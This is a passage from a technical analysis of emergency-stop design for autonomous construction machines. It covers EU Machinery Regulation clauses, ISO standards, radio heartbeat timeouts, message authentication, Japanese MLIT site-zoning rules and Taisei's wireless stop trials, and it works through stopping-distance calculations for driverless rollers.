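The European Commission's modest reason for the exception, given in its guide, is that a vehicle can reasonably stand in neutral with its engine running, whereas section 1.2.4.1 requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its actuators once it has stopped. For stopping a vehicle, the guide refers manufacturers to the first three paragraphs of section 3.3.3, which require brakes that keep the machine safe under all permitted loads, speeds and slopes. The driver must have a main brake and, where safety requires them, a parking brake and an independent emergency brake.

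This works well for a machine with a driver, who can use the brake pedal as an emergency stop, but a driverless machine has nobody to press the pedal. The list of situations in which a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically may not apply either, because remote control in the Regulation involves a driver. The remaining safeguards for an autonomous roller's travel are the rules on brakes, on protected zones or person-detecting sensors, and on safety functions that the machine performs by itself. The supervisor can also order a stop, but this depends on a view of the working area.

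None of these rules requires a latching button that lets a person on the fill stop the roller from driving. The rule that releasing a button must not restart the machine doesn't cover driving either. Section 1.2.3, on starting, still applies, but it permits automatic restarts.

A manufacturer could argue that the exception is limited by its reason and only permits the engine to keep running. That would be more sensible, but the sentence exempts driving from the whole of section 1.2.4. The guide's reference to section 3.3.3 also suggests that the Commission reads the exception broadly.

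Newer official texts do not settle the matter. The draft of edition 2.3 of the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) lists changes only on instructions, declarations and their digital formats. IBF Solutions lists four chapters of the new guide as published, and none is about stopping.

Manufacturers should not treat the exception as permission to leave the button out. Their risk assessment must still cover a roller driving towards someone, and the Regulation requires protective measures against risks that the design cannot eliminate. An assessor would want a good reason for omitting such a simple device.

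The guide is more helpful on emergency brakes. It accepts spring-applied brakes that engage when the power fails, even with nobody on board. ISO 17757 addresses the missing stop button more directly by requiring a remote means of stopping. The standard is voluntary, so a contractor who wants this protection should make it a condition of purchase.

### Which machines have to stop together

Under Section 1.2.4.4, the stop controls on machines designed to work together, including emergency stops, must also be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. For example, if an excavator is loading a dump truck and someone presses the truck's emergency stop because a worker is beside it, the excavator must also stop swinging its full bucket overhead.

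The exception for driving affects this rule too, because it is part of section 1.2.4. On the broad interpretation, the Regulation requires the truck's stop button to halt the excavator's arm but not a second truck that is reversing towards the same worker. Section 1.2.1, which has no exception for driving, partly fills the gap by requiring the safety-related parts of the control system to apply coherently to the whole of an assembly. "Coherently" is vague, so a manufacturer would have to work out what it means for six rollers.

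A stop device's span of control is the part of the machinery that the device controls. ISO 13850 has a clause on span of control, according to the contents list published by DIN. Under the Commission's guide, a manufacturer may divide an assembly into zones with their own stop devices if the zones are clearly defined, people can tell which machines belong to which zone, and work in one zone does not create hazards in another that has stopped.

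These conditions suit a factory, where conveyors stay in place. Rollers move between zones, so if somebody stops the northern half of the fill, the system has to halt the rollers there and keep the others out. Given the same brakes and delay as before, a roller approaching the boundary at 2 metres per second must receive its stop command at least 2.3 metres from the boundary. The button would also be hard to label, because the rollers it stops could change every few minutes.

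ISO 17757:2017 describes two systems for stopping groups of machines. It is unclear which machines the supervisor's all-stop covers, because the definition includes every autonomous machine in the operating zone, while the requirement includes only those under the operator's control. If two supervisors share the hypothetical site and each looks after three rollers, one press might stop three rollers or all six. The contractor should settle which before work starts.

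The standard requires a remote stop as an additional system when the risk assessment shows a need for it. A person carries a mobile device that stops every autonomous machine within a set range. The span of control moves with the person, which suits a surveyor better than fixed zones do. A roller just outside the range could still drive in after the person presses the stop, so the device would have to keep stopping machines as they arrive. The standard also allows the device to stop every machine in the zone, which is simpler and avoids this problem.

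Both systems bring machines to what the standard calls a halted state, in which all motion has stopped and an operator must act before work resumes. The standard separately defines a safe state as a condition of acceptable risk, whether the machine is operating or shut down. A halted machine can still be unsafe, and some machines are safer if they keep running for a while.

### When a sudden stop creates danger

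On a crane, for example, the quickest stop is not the safest. If the trolley is carrying a load at 1 metre per second on 20 metres of rope and stops dead, the load swings about 1.4 metres past the stopping point and then back. Slowing the trolley over several seconds reduces the swing. The crane must also hold the load after the stop, and the Commission's guide accepts that some components may need to stay under power to prevent parts of the machinery from falling.

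If an emergency stop cut a drone's power at a height of 20 metres, the drone would hit the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 kilometres per hour. A drone's lasting safe state is on the ground with its rotors still, so an emergency command should make it land, away from people if possible. Hovering helps only until the battery runs low. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop device where it would not reduce the risk, and ISO 13850 has a similar exception. Someone loading a drone on the ground may still need a way to stop its rotors and gripper immediately.

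Two machines carrying one beam depend on each other for their safe state. If both are moving at half a metre per second and one stops half a second late, it travels 25 centimetres further than the other. With rigid grips, this could bend the beam, pull it out of a grip or tip one of the machines. Both machines have to slow down at the same rate, and afterwards neither may open its grip or lower its end alone.

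Section 1.2.3 requires devices that ensure the correct order of starting and stopping where safety depends on it. The Commission's guide adds that incorrect start or stop signals should have no effect. In an emergency, though, pressing the button on either carrier should stop both together. The system must not ignore a press as incorrect because it was on the "wrong" carrier.

### Two rollers on a ramp

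Slopes cause trouble even for machines that share no load. Suppose two of the six invented rollers are driving down a ramp with a 10% slope, and the lower one has just reached level ground. There its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, and it stops in 1.3 metres. On the ramp, gravity cancels about two-thirds of that braking, so the upper roller needs 4 metres.

If both rollers begin braking at the same moment, the gap between them shrinks by 2.7 metres. If the upper roller receives the command half a second late, the gap shrinks by another metre. Two rollers 3.5 metres apart would then collide, even though all the brakes worked as designed.

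One remedy is to stop the rollers in order, with the upper one braking first while the lower one rolls on. This protects the machines but not the surveyor, who may be standing in front of the lower roller. Every second of delay brings that roller 2 metres closer. A larger gap is better, because both rollers can then brake at the same time and at full strength. On this ramp, a minimum gap of 6 metres, which an automatic limit could enforce, would leave a margin of more than 2 metres. A fixed stopping order makes more sense for machines that carry a load together.

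The lower roller is in a safe state once it stands on firm, level ground with its brakes on and its drum still. The upper roller needs more than this because gravity pulls it downhill with a force of about 12 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a small car. Standing in neutral with the engine running is not enough. Section 1.3.9 prohibits dangerous drift after a stop and has no exception for driving. Under the Commission's guide, a parking brake should also remain effective for as long as the machine is parked. A spring-applied brake meets this need well because it engages when hydraulic pressure is lost.

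The lower roller's brakes absorb about 24 kilojoules during the stop. The upper roller's brakes absorb about 72 kilojoules because it also loses height as it slows down. If the upper roller stops 3 metres above the foot of the ramp, it still has about 350 kilojoules of potential energy, roughly 15 times its kinetic energy before the stop.

Section 1.6.3 requires a safe way to release the energy that remains in a machine's circuits after it is isolated from its energy sources. This can relieve hydraulic pressure, but the roller still has energy from its height on the ramp. It could roll down if a mechanic releases the brake to tow it, so the manufacturer's instructions should require wedges under the drum first.

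The restart should begin with finding out why somebody pressed the button. That person, or someone who has spoken to them, then releases the button. The supervisor checks that the fill is clear and the protective devices are working, and starts the lower roller before the upper one. The control system should reject the opposite order. It should also keep the upper roller's brake on until the drive is holding the machine's weight. ISO 17757 provides for an "approach mode" in which a machine won't move unless somebody on board intervenes, which helps if a mechanic has to work on one of the rollers.

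Restarting is more urgent if a roller has trapped somebody, because a stopped roller keeps its weight on them. The Regulation requires the instructions for use to cover the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". The supervisor may be unable to restart the roller remotely, because a scanner that detects the trapped person will rightly block the start command. Rescuers therefore need suitable lifting gear or a way to move the roller slowly while standing beside it. The contractor should practise the rescue before the first shift.

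### One machine, one zone or the whole fleet

The choice between these three spans of control depends on the reason for the stop.

| What stops | Suitable use on the invented site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One roller | A fault that affects only that roller, such as low oil pressure | The other five may drive close to anyone who walks out to it |
| One zone | Planned survey work in a clearly marked part of the fill | Rollers cross boundaries, and people may misjudge which ones will stop |
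| The whole fleet | An emergency, especially when its cause or location is unclear | Work takes longer to resume, and some machines may need a different kind of stop |

Every emergency stop should halt all six rollers. A person in danger has no time to work out which roller is the problem, and the system cannot determine from a button press why someone pressed it. The supervisor can stop a single roller with an ordinary stop command. If a restart takes ten minutes, one press loses a total of one machine-hour across the six rollers, which is a modest loss for a rare event. If presses become frequent, people may start to hesitate before pressing the button, and the contractor should deal with the causes before considering stops that halt fewer rollers.

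A mixed fleet needs a single stop command that triggers different responses in different machines. Rollers would brake at once, a crane would slow down and hold its load, two machines carrying a beam would stop together, and a drone would land. The manufacturer has to define each machine's safe state in advance and test the combinations, since a halted roller might be blocking the spot where a drone needs to land.

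Developers also have a commercial reason to stop as few machines as possible. Kasahara, Akinari and colleagues (2024), in *Development of CPS Platform for Autonomous Construction*, describe software they tried with a backhoe and a crawler dump truck. The software schedules work with behaviour trees, which are branching plans that determine a machine's next action. In a conventional behaviour tree, machines that need to synchronise must share one task, so a problem with one machine requires stopping the whole task, including parts the problem does not affect. The team added a shared store of information so that separate tasks can coordinate.

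Stopping only the truck could let the backhoe keep digging while the truck waits for a repair. This is safe only if the two jobs are independent at that moment. If the backhoe is about to empty its bucket when the truck stops short, the load may land on the ground or on somebody standing there. The emergency stop should also not depend on the scheduling software, because a crash in that software may be the reason somebody presses the button.

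## Getting a stop signal to every machine by radio

A portable stop button depends on radio, whether a surveyor presses it on the fill or a supervisor presses it in another town, and some radio messages never arrive. Suppose each of the six hypothetical rollers misses 1% of messages, independently of the others. The chance that all six receive a stop command broadcast once is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%, so at least one roller keeps driving about 5.9% of the time, or one press in 17.

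Repeating the command helps against random losses. If the transmitter sends it five times, a given roller misses all five only once in ten billion attempts. But repetition is useless if the transmitter's battery is flat or a spoil heap blocks the signal. Each roller could also acknowledge the command, which would let the supervisor see if one had not responded but would not stop it.

### Permission that expires

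Engineers therefore design the rollers to stop when they lose the signal. The transmitter keeps sending a heartbeat signal, a short repeated message that permits the rollers to run. Each valid message restarts a countdown timer on the roller, and the roller stops if the timer runs out. The length of the countdown, called the timeout, is a fraction of a second or so. Pressing the button makes the transmitter stop sending the message, and a flat battery, a broken aerial or a blocked path has the same effect.

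A good design also sends an explicit stop message when somebody presses the button. Each roller in the example has a 99% chance of receiving the first copy and braking at once. A roller that misses it stops when its permission runs out.

When the messages stop, a roller cannot always detect whether the surveyor pressed the button or only walked behind a truck. If the rollers resumed work as soon as the signal returned, they could start moving towards someone who had just stopped them. The simplest safe rule is to treat every timeout like an emergency stop and wait for a person to restart the machine. Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT) took this approach in its draft safety rules in early 2024. Under the draft, an automated machine must stop when it loses contact with the system that manages it, and nobody may release the stop until they have confirmed that the surroundings are safe. MLIT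 issued the first version of the rules, *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*, in March 2024.

### What each message has to contain

A permission message needs several checks, because a roller that accepts a wrong one may keep driving after somebody has pressed the button.

A checksum helps the roller detect garbled messages. The transmitter calculates a number from the message's contents and sends it with the message, and the roller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. At ten messages a second and a 1% error rate, each roller could receive 360 garbled messages an hour. A 16-bit checksum would let one through about every 180 hours, and a 32-bit checksum about once in 12 million hours. Most of these errors would be harmless, but the longer checksum adds only two bytes to each message.

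Each permission carries a higher number than the one before, and the roller ignores any permission whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. Otherwise, an old copy delayed in the network could restart the timer after the surveyor had pressed the button.

The roller cannot detect a steady delay from the numbering, however. If a congested mobile network holds every message for three seconds, permissions still arrive in the right order at ten a second. When the surveyor presses the button, the roller keeps receiving old permissions for three seconds and travels another 6 metres. One remedy is for the roller to send a new random number, which the transmitter must include in its next permission. The roller counts the permission's validity from the moment it sent the number, so a late reply has already expired when it arrives. This requires a two-way radio, which the simplest remote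 controls lack.

Pairing links a transmitter to particular machines before work starts. Without it, a transmitter on a neighbouring site could keep the rollers running. Pairing is harder when several people carry stop devices, because each roller then needs current permission from every device on the fill. A surveyor has to sign the device off before going home, or the rollers will stop when it goes out of range, but the system must not treat a flat battery as signing off.

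The international standard IEC 62745 covers cableless control systems for machinery, and IEC 61784-3 covers safety-related communication over industrial networks. Neither is free, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer which editions it applied and what loss rate, timeout and undetected error rate it assumed. The contractor has to measure the radio's performance on site, because a certificate cannot establish how well it works behind a particular spoil heap.

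### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout stops the rollers quickly after a press but also stops them whenever a few messages go missing. The table shows this trade-off for the six invented rollers, assuming that each is due one message every 100 milliseconds and that each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost. Together the rollers should receive 216,000 messages an hour.

| Consecutive losses before a roller stops | Delay | Distance covered at 2 m/s | Needless stops across six rollers |
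|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | About 21 an hour |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.6 m | About one every 5 hours |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.8 m | About one every 470 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | About one every 47,000 hours |

With a limit of two losses, the site would hardly function. If each restart took two minutes, the supervisor would spend 42 minutes of every hour restarting rollers. On these figures, a limit of five looks clearly better, because it almost eliminates needless stops and adds 60 centimetres of travel.

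Real losses, however, come in bursts. When a roller drives behind a parked truck, or another transmitter occupies the channel for a second, every message fails until the path or channel is clear. Suppose the rollers still lose 1% of messages on average, but always in separate one-second outages. Each roller then has 36 outages an hour, all longer than a 0.5-second timeout. The fleet therefore makes 216 needless stops an hour, about ten million times the estimated rate of one every 47,000 hours.

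Bursts also make the 5.9% figure for a single command unreliable. If all six rollers always lose signal together because of a shared obstruction, there is a 1% chance that none of them receives the command, compared with one in a trillion if losses are independent.

Sending messages more often doesn't solve the problem, because messages sent close together tend to fail together. A contractor needs to measure how long the outages last by driving the rollers along every lane, with other machines in their usual places, and recording the gaps between messages. If most gaps last under a second, the contractor can accept a one-second timeout and plan for the extra 2 metres of travel. If they last longer, the radio needs improving.

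A second radio on a different frequency can cover signal outages on the first, but the manufacturer has to decide how to combine the two. If permission on either channel keeps a roller running, short outages cause fewer stops, but a faulty transmitter that keeps sending permission on one channel can defeat the stop button. Requiring permission on both channels prevents a single faulty transmitter from doing this, but the roller stops needlessly more often.

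In MLIT's summary of 17 trials of automated and remote-controlled machines, the time between losing the signal and triggering a stop ranges from 0.2 seconds for a dump truck and bulldozer on Wi-Fi to 10 seconds for an asphalt paver on eight mobile lines. The paver's setting was adjustable, and it moved at only about 2 kilometres per hour, so it would travel less than 6 metres in 10 seconds. The hypothetical rollers would travel 20 metres in that time. In MLIT's comparison table, the machine most like them, a driverless vibrating roller, stopped after one second without a signal. Another team used a two-second timeout over several mobile lines and concluded that half a second would be better.

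The published figures need checking. The summary gives about one second for a trial of two excavators by Kobelco and the contractor Hazama Ando. The comparison table, which omits company names, gives about five seconds for what appears to be the same trial. A machine moving at 2 metres per second would travel about 8 metres in those four extra seconds.

### What the law requires when the connection fails

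Section 1.2.6 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that no hazardous situation arise when the power supply or communication network connection is interrupted, fluctuates or returns after a break. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once somebody has given a stop command. Section 1.2.1 adds that a failed or faulty connection in a wireless control must not create a hazardous situation.

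Neither section explicitly requires the machine to stop. In principle, a roller that loses its connection could finish its lane if its own sensors protected everyone nearby. The older Machinery Directive is stricter, requiring machines under cableless control to stop automatically when they do not receive the correct control signals, including when communication is lost.

Section 3.2.4 of the new Regulation largely closes this gap for supervised machines. It requires that an autonomous machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active, and a function whose link carries no information or orders can hardly count as active. But the section sets no time limit, and it applies only "where relevant".

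Section 3.3.3 is more precise and requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if the driver loses control, the machine receives a stop signal, a safety-related part has a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition describes a heartbeat signal with a timeout. It is uncertain whether these requirements apply to a machine in autonomous mode.

The wording suggests that the list does not cover autonomous machines. It refers to remote-controlled machinery, and an autonomous roller has no driver who could lose control. Section 3.3.3 also sets separate conditions for autonomous machines a few lines later, so the drafters could have included those machines in the list.

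The opposing argument relies on section 3.3, which requires an autonomous machine to perform the safety functions by itself "as set out in this section". If "this section" includes section 3.3.3, the automatic stops are among those functions. The drafters use "section" broadly in section 3.1.1, which defines terms "for the purposes of this section" even though terms such as "supervisor" appear only in later parts of the same chapter. On this broad reading, the last three conditions would apply to the rollers and the first would have no effect.

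The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but it would oddly require a roller to stop within a specified time of losing its signal while somebody steered it from a desk, and not after that person switched it to autonomous mode. It could also permit machines like the autonomous mower in one Japanese trial, which received its route and then drove without any automatic check on the connection, according to MLIT. Its manager could stop it from an app, but not during an outage. The mower did have other protection, including a camera that detected people, a bumper sensor and a stop switch on its side.

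A manufacturer would do well to meet the last three conditions in every mode. A heartbeat design already meets two of them, and any safety-related control system should detect its own faults. Meeting them in every mode also avoids a dispute with a market surveillance authority over what "this section" means.

### Taisei's wireless stop

In August 2023, the Japanese contractor Taisei and the University of Tokyo described a radio stop system they had developed together. A person watching the machines carries a transmitter that continually sends a permission signal to a receiver on each machine. If the signal breaks off, the machine makes an emergency stop.

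Hiroaki Aoki, who leads the Taisei office responsible for the work, listed four test cases that December. The machine stopped when somebody pressed the button, when the battery ran out and when the signal was lost. It did not begin automatic operation if the stop switch was already faulty. The last case matters because a person may carry a broken switch for weeks without needing it. Aoki also said that engineers can swap the system's radio so that each site can choose a frequency its other equipment does not use.

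The standard version uses digital simple radio, a Japanese service that needs registration but no qualified radio operator. Taisei's version works at about 351 megahertz. The signal reached up to 9 kilometres in open terrain, but about 1 kilometre in the ministry's field trial, where many buildings were in the way. That would still easily cover the invented fill, but a range measured in open terrain is a poor guide to the range on a particular site.

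The ministry's trial involved one machine. MLIT reported that its engine stopped within one second of a button press or a confirmed loss of signal. The comparison table includes an unnamed excavator trial that matches Taisei's design. In that trial, the receiver waited one second before treating the signal as lost. Together, these delays could reach two seconds. One of the hypothetical rollers would travel up to 4 metres in that time, not counting any distance it moves after the engine stops. The testers also found that the button stuck out so far that someone could press it by accident, and recommended a cover.

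Taisei has also used the system in real work, fitting it in the 2023 financial year to automated 55-tonne dump trucks at the quarry for the Naruse Dam. The person monitoring the trucks from the control room had a stop button within reach. According to Aoki, the system had never triggered by December 2023. A lost signal would also have triggered it, so the radio link must have been reliable, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the hours of operation.

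Stopping several machines at once came later. Aoki, too, argued that picking out the right machine takes too long in an emergency. *On-site verification of a wireless emergency stop system* (Ichimura, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a simultaneous stop over digital simple radio, carried out with the radio manufacturer Circuit Design. The openly published delay and range figures still come from the one-machine trial. The testers in that trial had not settled how to organise the restart of several machines. A buyer with six rollers should ask for the delay on the slowest machine and the time between the first and last machines stopping.

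For supervisors far from the site, Taisei offers a version that uses LTE-M, a mobile network technology for connected devices. It works wherever the network has coverage, but the permission signal depends on a phone company's equipment. Ichimura, Aoki and colleagues tested this version for off-site remote operation with Soliton Systems, a maker of video transmission equipment, and describe the test in *Field Verification in the "Council for Automation and Autonomy in Construction Machinery Operations"* (2025). No delay figures for this version are public.

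In one trial summarised by MLIT, control data for a test vehicle took 100 to 200 milliseconds to travel to a cloud server and back over LTE (ordinary 4G). In another, an excavator travelling at 3 kilometres per hour stopped in 1.5 seconds on a short-range radio and 1.8 seconds over LTE. Average delays of this size are tolerable for a heartbeat signal. Long gaps in the signal are a greater concern. Soliton Systems acknowledged in 2024 that LTE reception on construction sites can be unstable, and it uses several LTE lines at once to compensate. Taisei added satellite links in 2025 for tests of remote operation from up to several hundred kilometres away, according to DECN's *Taisei Corporation Achieves Multiple Successes in Ultra-Remote Operation of Construction Machinery* (2025).

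Japanese industry bodies want some of these features in official guidance. Construction machinery manufacturers told an expert group at the labour ministry that machines should stop when communication fails and have an emergency stop separate from the control system. They also asked for standards on delay and reliability, according to the group's interim report of June 2026. The contractors' federation described stopping all unmanned machines at once when trouble occurs on a site where several are working.

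### Jamming and forged messages

A jammer transmits noise that drowns out other signals. If the rollers waited for a stop command, a jammer could disable the stop button without anyone noticing. With expiring permission, jamming stops the rollers because their permission to move is not renewed. The contractor loses working time, but the surveyor is safe as long as stopping is itself safe. A contractor who has frequent interference might still lengthen the timeout to keep the work going, so the timeout should be a protected safety setting that site staff cannot change.

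Forged messages are a greater threat to this design. An attacker who can imitate the permission signal can keep a roller moving after somebody has pressed the button. A checksum doesn't prevent this, because anyone who knows the method can calculate a correct one. The transmitter has to add an authentication code calculated with a secret key that only the paired devices hold. An attacker could also record a genuine permission and play it back later, but the message number or the roller's fresh random number would let the roller detect the copy.

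The European Union's Regulation makes this a safety matter. Under section 1.2.1, control systems must, where the risks call for it, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.1.9 requires software and data that are critical for compliance to be adequately protected against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. The rule that a machine may respond only to its intended control units refers to remote-controlled machinery, so, as with the four automatic stops, it is unclear whether it applies to autonomous machines.

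Security in the Japanese trials ranged from authenticated messages to none. MLIT reported that one team used a short-range radio without any security measures, and that the makers of a Bluetooth stop button disguised its signal. Disguising a signal may deter a casual intruder, but it does not prove who sent the message. A simple radio may have been reasonable in these supervised trials, but a product for sale in the EU would need stronger security.

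### Dead spots and relayed messages

A roller that enters a radio dead spot stops there, and somebody has to walk out to it because permission to restart cannot reach it. The cheapest remedy is to survey reception beforehand and route lanes around the dead spots. The contractor has to repeat the survey as the fill rises and spoil heaps move.

More base stations also help, but a moving machine then has to switch from one to the next, and a slow switch can take longer than the timeout. *建設現場における無人化施工向け無線LANシステムのローミング技術と応用に関する検討* (畑本, 清水 and 松林) examines this switching for wireless networks on unmanned sites. NTT (2026) and Taisei instead used private 5G and 60-gigahertz wireless LAN for different tasks while controlling several machines from one console.

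The machines can also pass messages to each other. A roller behind a heap may be unable to receive the transmitter's signal but have a clear path to another roller. Each extra hop adds delay and another chance of losing the message. If every hop independently loses 1% of messages, a roller three hops away misses about 3%. If rollers stop after two missed messages in a row, that roller would stop needlessly about 31 times an hour, compared with fewer than four for one in direct contact. A relaying roller has to keep its radio on after it stops, or every roller that depends on it will stop too.

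Relays can create a more dangerous fault in a swarm. If each robot accepts a neighbour's "all is well" message as permission to continue, two robots could keep each other running indefinitely after the surveyor has pressed the button. To prevent this, only the stop devices that people control should be able to create a permission. Robots may pass it on but must not alter or renew it, and its validity period must start when it is created, however many robots relay it.

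In its excavator trial, the Japanese start-up ARAV sent ordinary commands over a Wi-Fi mesh network, in which devices pass on each other's messages. The emergency stop used a separate two-way radio in the 429 and 920 megahertz bands, without relays, and took 0.15 seconds, according to MLIT. The excavator also stopped automatically if it went out of range of the portable stop device. This automatic stop is useful as a last resort, but it cannot mark the edge of a work area because radio range changes with the terrain and the weather.

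## Keeping people away from moving machines

To keep people and machines apart, a site needs something more dependable than radio range. Section 3.3.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation gives the maker of an autonomous machine two options. The machine can work in "an enclosed zone fitted with a peripheral protection system" made up of guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Whether it needs one or both depends on the risk assessment.

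The enclosed zone is awkward for manufacturers because they sell the machine but the contractor puts up the fence. Section 3.6.3.3 helps by requiring the instructions to specify the characteristics of the machine's travel areas, working areas and danger zones. For the six hypothetical rollers, the instructions could state how strong the fence must be, how far it must stand from the lanes and what must happen when somebody opens the gate. A row of traffic cones would probably not qualify as a guard or a protective device, because it only shows people where they should not go. A guard is a physical barrier, and a protective device has to act, for example by stopping the rollers when a person breaks a light beam.

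On-board detection lets a machine work without a fence, as Bedrock says its excavators do. The Regulation allows this in principle, but section 3.3.3 sets no detection distance or minimum detection rate, so the manufacturer has to justify both. On the invented fill, neither a fence nor on-board detection is enough alone. A fence keeps out passers-by whom a scanner might miss, but it doesn't protect the surveyor who has to work inside it.

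### Japan's three areas

Japanese guidance starts by separating people from machines. Version 1.0 of MLIT's safety rules for automated construction divides a site into three areas. The rules describe standard measures, which a contractor may replace with others that reduce the risk equally well.

| Area | Who or what may be there | On the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned | Automated machines, and in principle no people, even inside vehicles | The fill where the six rollers work |
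| Restricted | In principle nobody; a machine that behaves unexpectedly must not get beyond this area | A strip around the fill |
| Manned | People and machines with drivers, and in principle no automated or remote-controlled machines | The rest of the site |

The restricted area is a buffer. MLIT's earlier June 2023 guideline for field trials explains why it is needed. If a roller leaves the unmanned area, a sensor may detect this and stop it, or a person watching may press a stop button. Both take time, so neither can protect somebody standing right beside the boundary. Under Version 1.0, a contractor can leave out the buffer only if a strong enough fence, an obstacle or the terrain physically prevents the machines from getting out. The guideline warns that a weak fence does not count as a physical boundary for a large machine.

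Trucks with drivers may still have to bring material to the fill. The rules allow a relay zone for them at the edge of the restricted area. Manned machines may enter it temporarily once the contractor has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but drivers must stay in their cabs and nobody may walk there. According to MLIT, Hazama Ando set up such a zone at the Ishioka tunnel, north-east of Tokyo, where an automated excavator loaded spoil into trucks with drivers. The arrangement relies on drivers obeying the rules, because a driver who climbs down to check a tailgate is on foot beside a machine set up to work only with trucks.

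The contractor must mark the boundaries so that people can recognise them, and must take measures to keep each type of machine in its own area. Watching the boundaries is desirable but not required, and a contractor who does so must name a person responsible for it. Version 1.0 requires procedures for entering and leaving the unmanned area but does not describe a gate. The 2023 guideline describes a gate as a deliberate opening where the contractor controls and records who and what goes through, preferably with an electronic system. An interlock can connect the gate to the machines. A site can also have an outer and an inner gate, with only trained workers and registered machines allowed through the inner one.

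Four groups share responsibility. Manufacturers reduce the machine's risks and explain those that remain. Sellers pass that information on. Contractors decide whether the machine suits the site, and users operate it as instructed. Contractors have the most to do, and need a plan with 14 headings, including the layout of the areas, refuelling, changes of attachment, breakdowns, emergency contacts and training. Sellers and contractors may not alter a machine or its software in a way that weakens the manufacturer's safety measures unless the manufacturer agrees. A site manager who wants to shrink the rollers' detection range because they keep stopping unnecessarily would therefore need the manufacturer's agreement first.

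The rules also require every automated machine to have an emergency stop, preferably with more than one way to trigger it. Starting the engine must not by itself set the machine moving. Lamps must show the machine's current state, unless entry is physically difficult and the state is visible by other means. But the rules only recommend that the contractor and developers consider whether the machine needs a function for detecting people.

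The difference between the Japanese and European approaches matters to exporters. A Japanese contractor can satisfy Version 1.0 with marked areas and a buffer, without any person detection. If cones mark those areas, the same site would probably meet neither option in section 3.3.3 of the European Regulation.

The Japanese rules are also guidance rather than law. A government reform plan that MLIT presented to its automation council in March 2026 notes that workplace safety legislation sets no specific duties for remote-controlled or unmanned construction machines. Firms hesitate to use the machines, according to the plan, because they do not know what would satisfy the law.

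### What Version 2.0 changed

MLIT completed Version 2.0 in the 2024 financial year, after trying out the first version on four public projects: the main body of the Naruse Dam, the dam's quarry, the Ishioka tunnel, and an erosion-control dam on the volcano Mount Asama. The contractors reported putting barricades around the unmanned and restricted areas. They also reported using laser scanners, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and magnetic-field tags to detect people and obstacles, which the rules did not require. At the quarry, the driverless trucks also stopped if satellite positioning showed that they had left their route, according to MLIT.

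The main change is a separate risk assessment by the manufacturer. At the design stage, the manufacturer has to identify the machine's hazards, estimate each risk, reduce it and tell the contractor what risk remains. The contractor then uses this information in the site assessment. Where electronic controls reduce a risk, the draft revision refers manufacturers to a 2016 government guideline on functional safety. The ministry describes changes only to risk assessment, so the three areas appear to be unchanged.

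MLIT planned to apply the revised rules on its own projects from the 2025 financial year while it continued to study what functions the machines should have. Developers in a second round of trials had asked for more detail. Some wanted the rules to require overhead cameras with a resolution of at least two megapixels, while others thought the rules should describe only the result and let developers choose the equipment. For now, a buyer can ask the manufacturer for a list of remaining risks, but the rules do not specify a detection distance to check a scanner against.

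### Zones in the ISO standards

The ISO standards give little more help in laying out a zone. In the 2017 edition of ISO 17757, the operating zone helps to define which machines an all-stop halts. Part 3 of the agricultural standard, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), is entirely about autonomous operating zones, but its scope expressly excludes the zone itself, so it does not prescribe where the zone should be or what kind of boundary it should have.

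Part 3 instead covers the systems that keep a machine from straying across the boundary. Its design principles deal with boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults. Part 2, on obstacle protection, covers people who walk in. The European edition of part 3 lists the requirements of the old Machinery Directive that it covers, which include the reliability of control systems but not stopping or the travelling function. Following part 3 would therefore not show that a driverless roller can stop in time, but the roller's maker could still use the headings as a checklist, for example by asking what the roller does when it loses its position near the edge of the fill.

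### How much distance a stop needs

ISO 13855 covers how far a safeguard, such as a light curtain, must be from the hazard behind it. The basic calculation multiplies a person's approach speed by the time from detection until the machine stops, then adds an allowance for how far the person can reach or move before the sensor reacts. The usual figure for walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. If a fixed press stops half a second after a person breaks the beam, the beam must be at least 0.8 metres from the press, plus the allowance.

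A press stays where it is, but a roller keeps moving towards the person while it brakes, so the calculation needs the roller's own stopping distance as well. If v is the roller's speed, t the delay before braking, a the deceleration, K the person's speed and C the allowance, the required distance S is:

S = (vt + v²/2a) + K(t + v/a) + C

The first bracket is the distance the roller travels, and the second part is the distance the person walks in the same time. Suppose one of the invented rollers is moving at 2 metres per second, its brakes act after 0.8 seconds, and loose fill limits its deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. The roller takes 2.8 seconds to stop and travels 3.6 metres. A person walking towards it covers 4.5 metres in that time, so the roller and the person need about 8.1 metres between them, before any allowance for sensor error. With the better brakes and shorter delay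 assumed in earlier sections, the distance would be 5.3 metres.

The 0.8-second delay is realistic. In one of the trials MLIT summarised, the electronics company NEC reported about the same delay for an emergency stop triggered by its gate monitoring.

Speed has a large effect on the result, as the table shows for the same delay and brakes.

| Roller speed | Roller travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
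|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.1 m | 2.6 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.3 m | 2.9 m | 4.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.3 m | 3.7 m | 6.0 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 3.6 m | 4.5 m | 8.1 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance at every speed in the table. Assuming that the person walks steadily towards the roller is cautious, since most people do not. But a surveyor looking at an instrument might, and somebody running would need more room. The figures also apply only to level ground. On a ramp with a 10% slope, gravity would cancel almost all of the assumed braking for a roller driving downhill, so it would hardly slow down.

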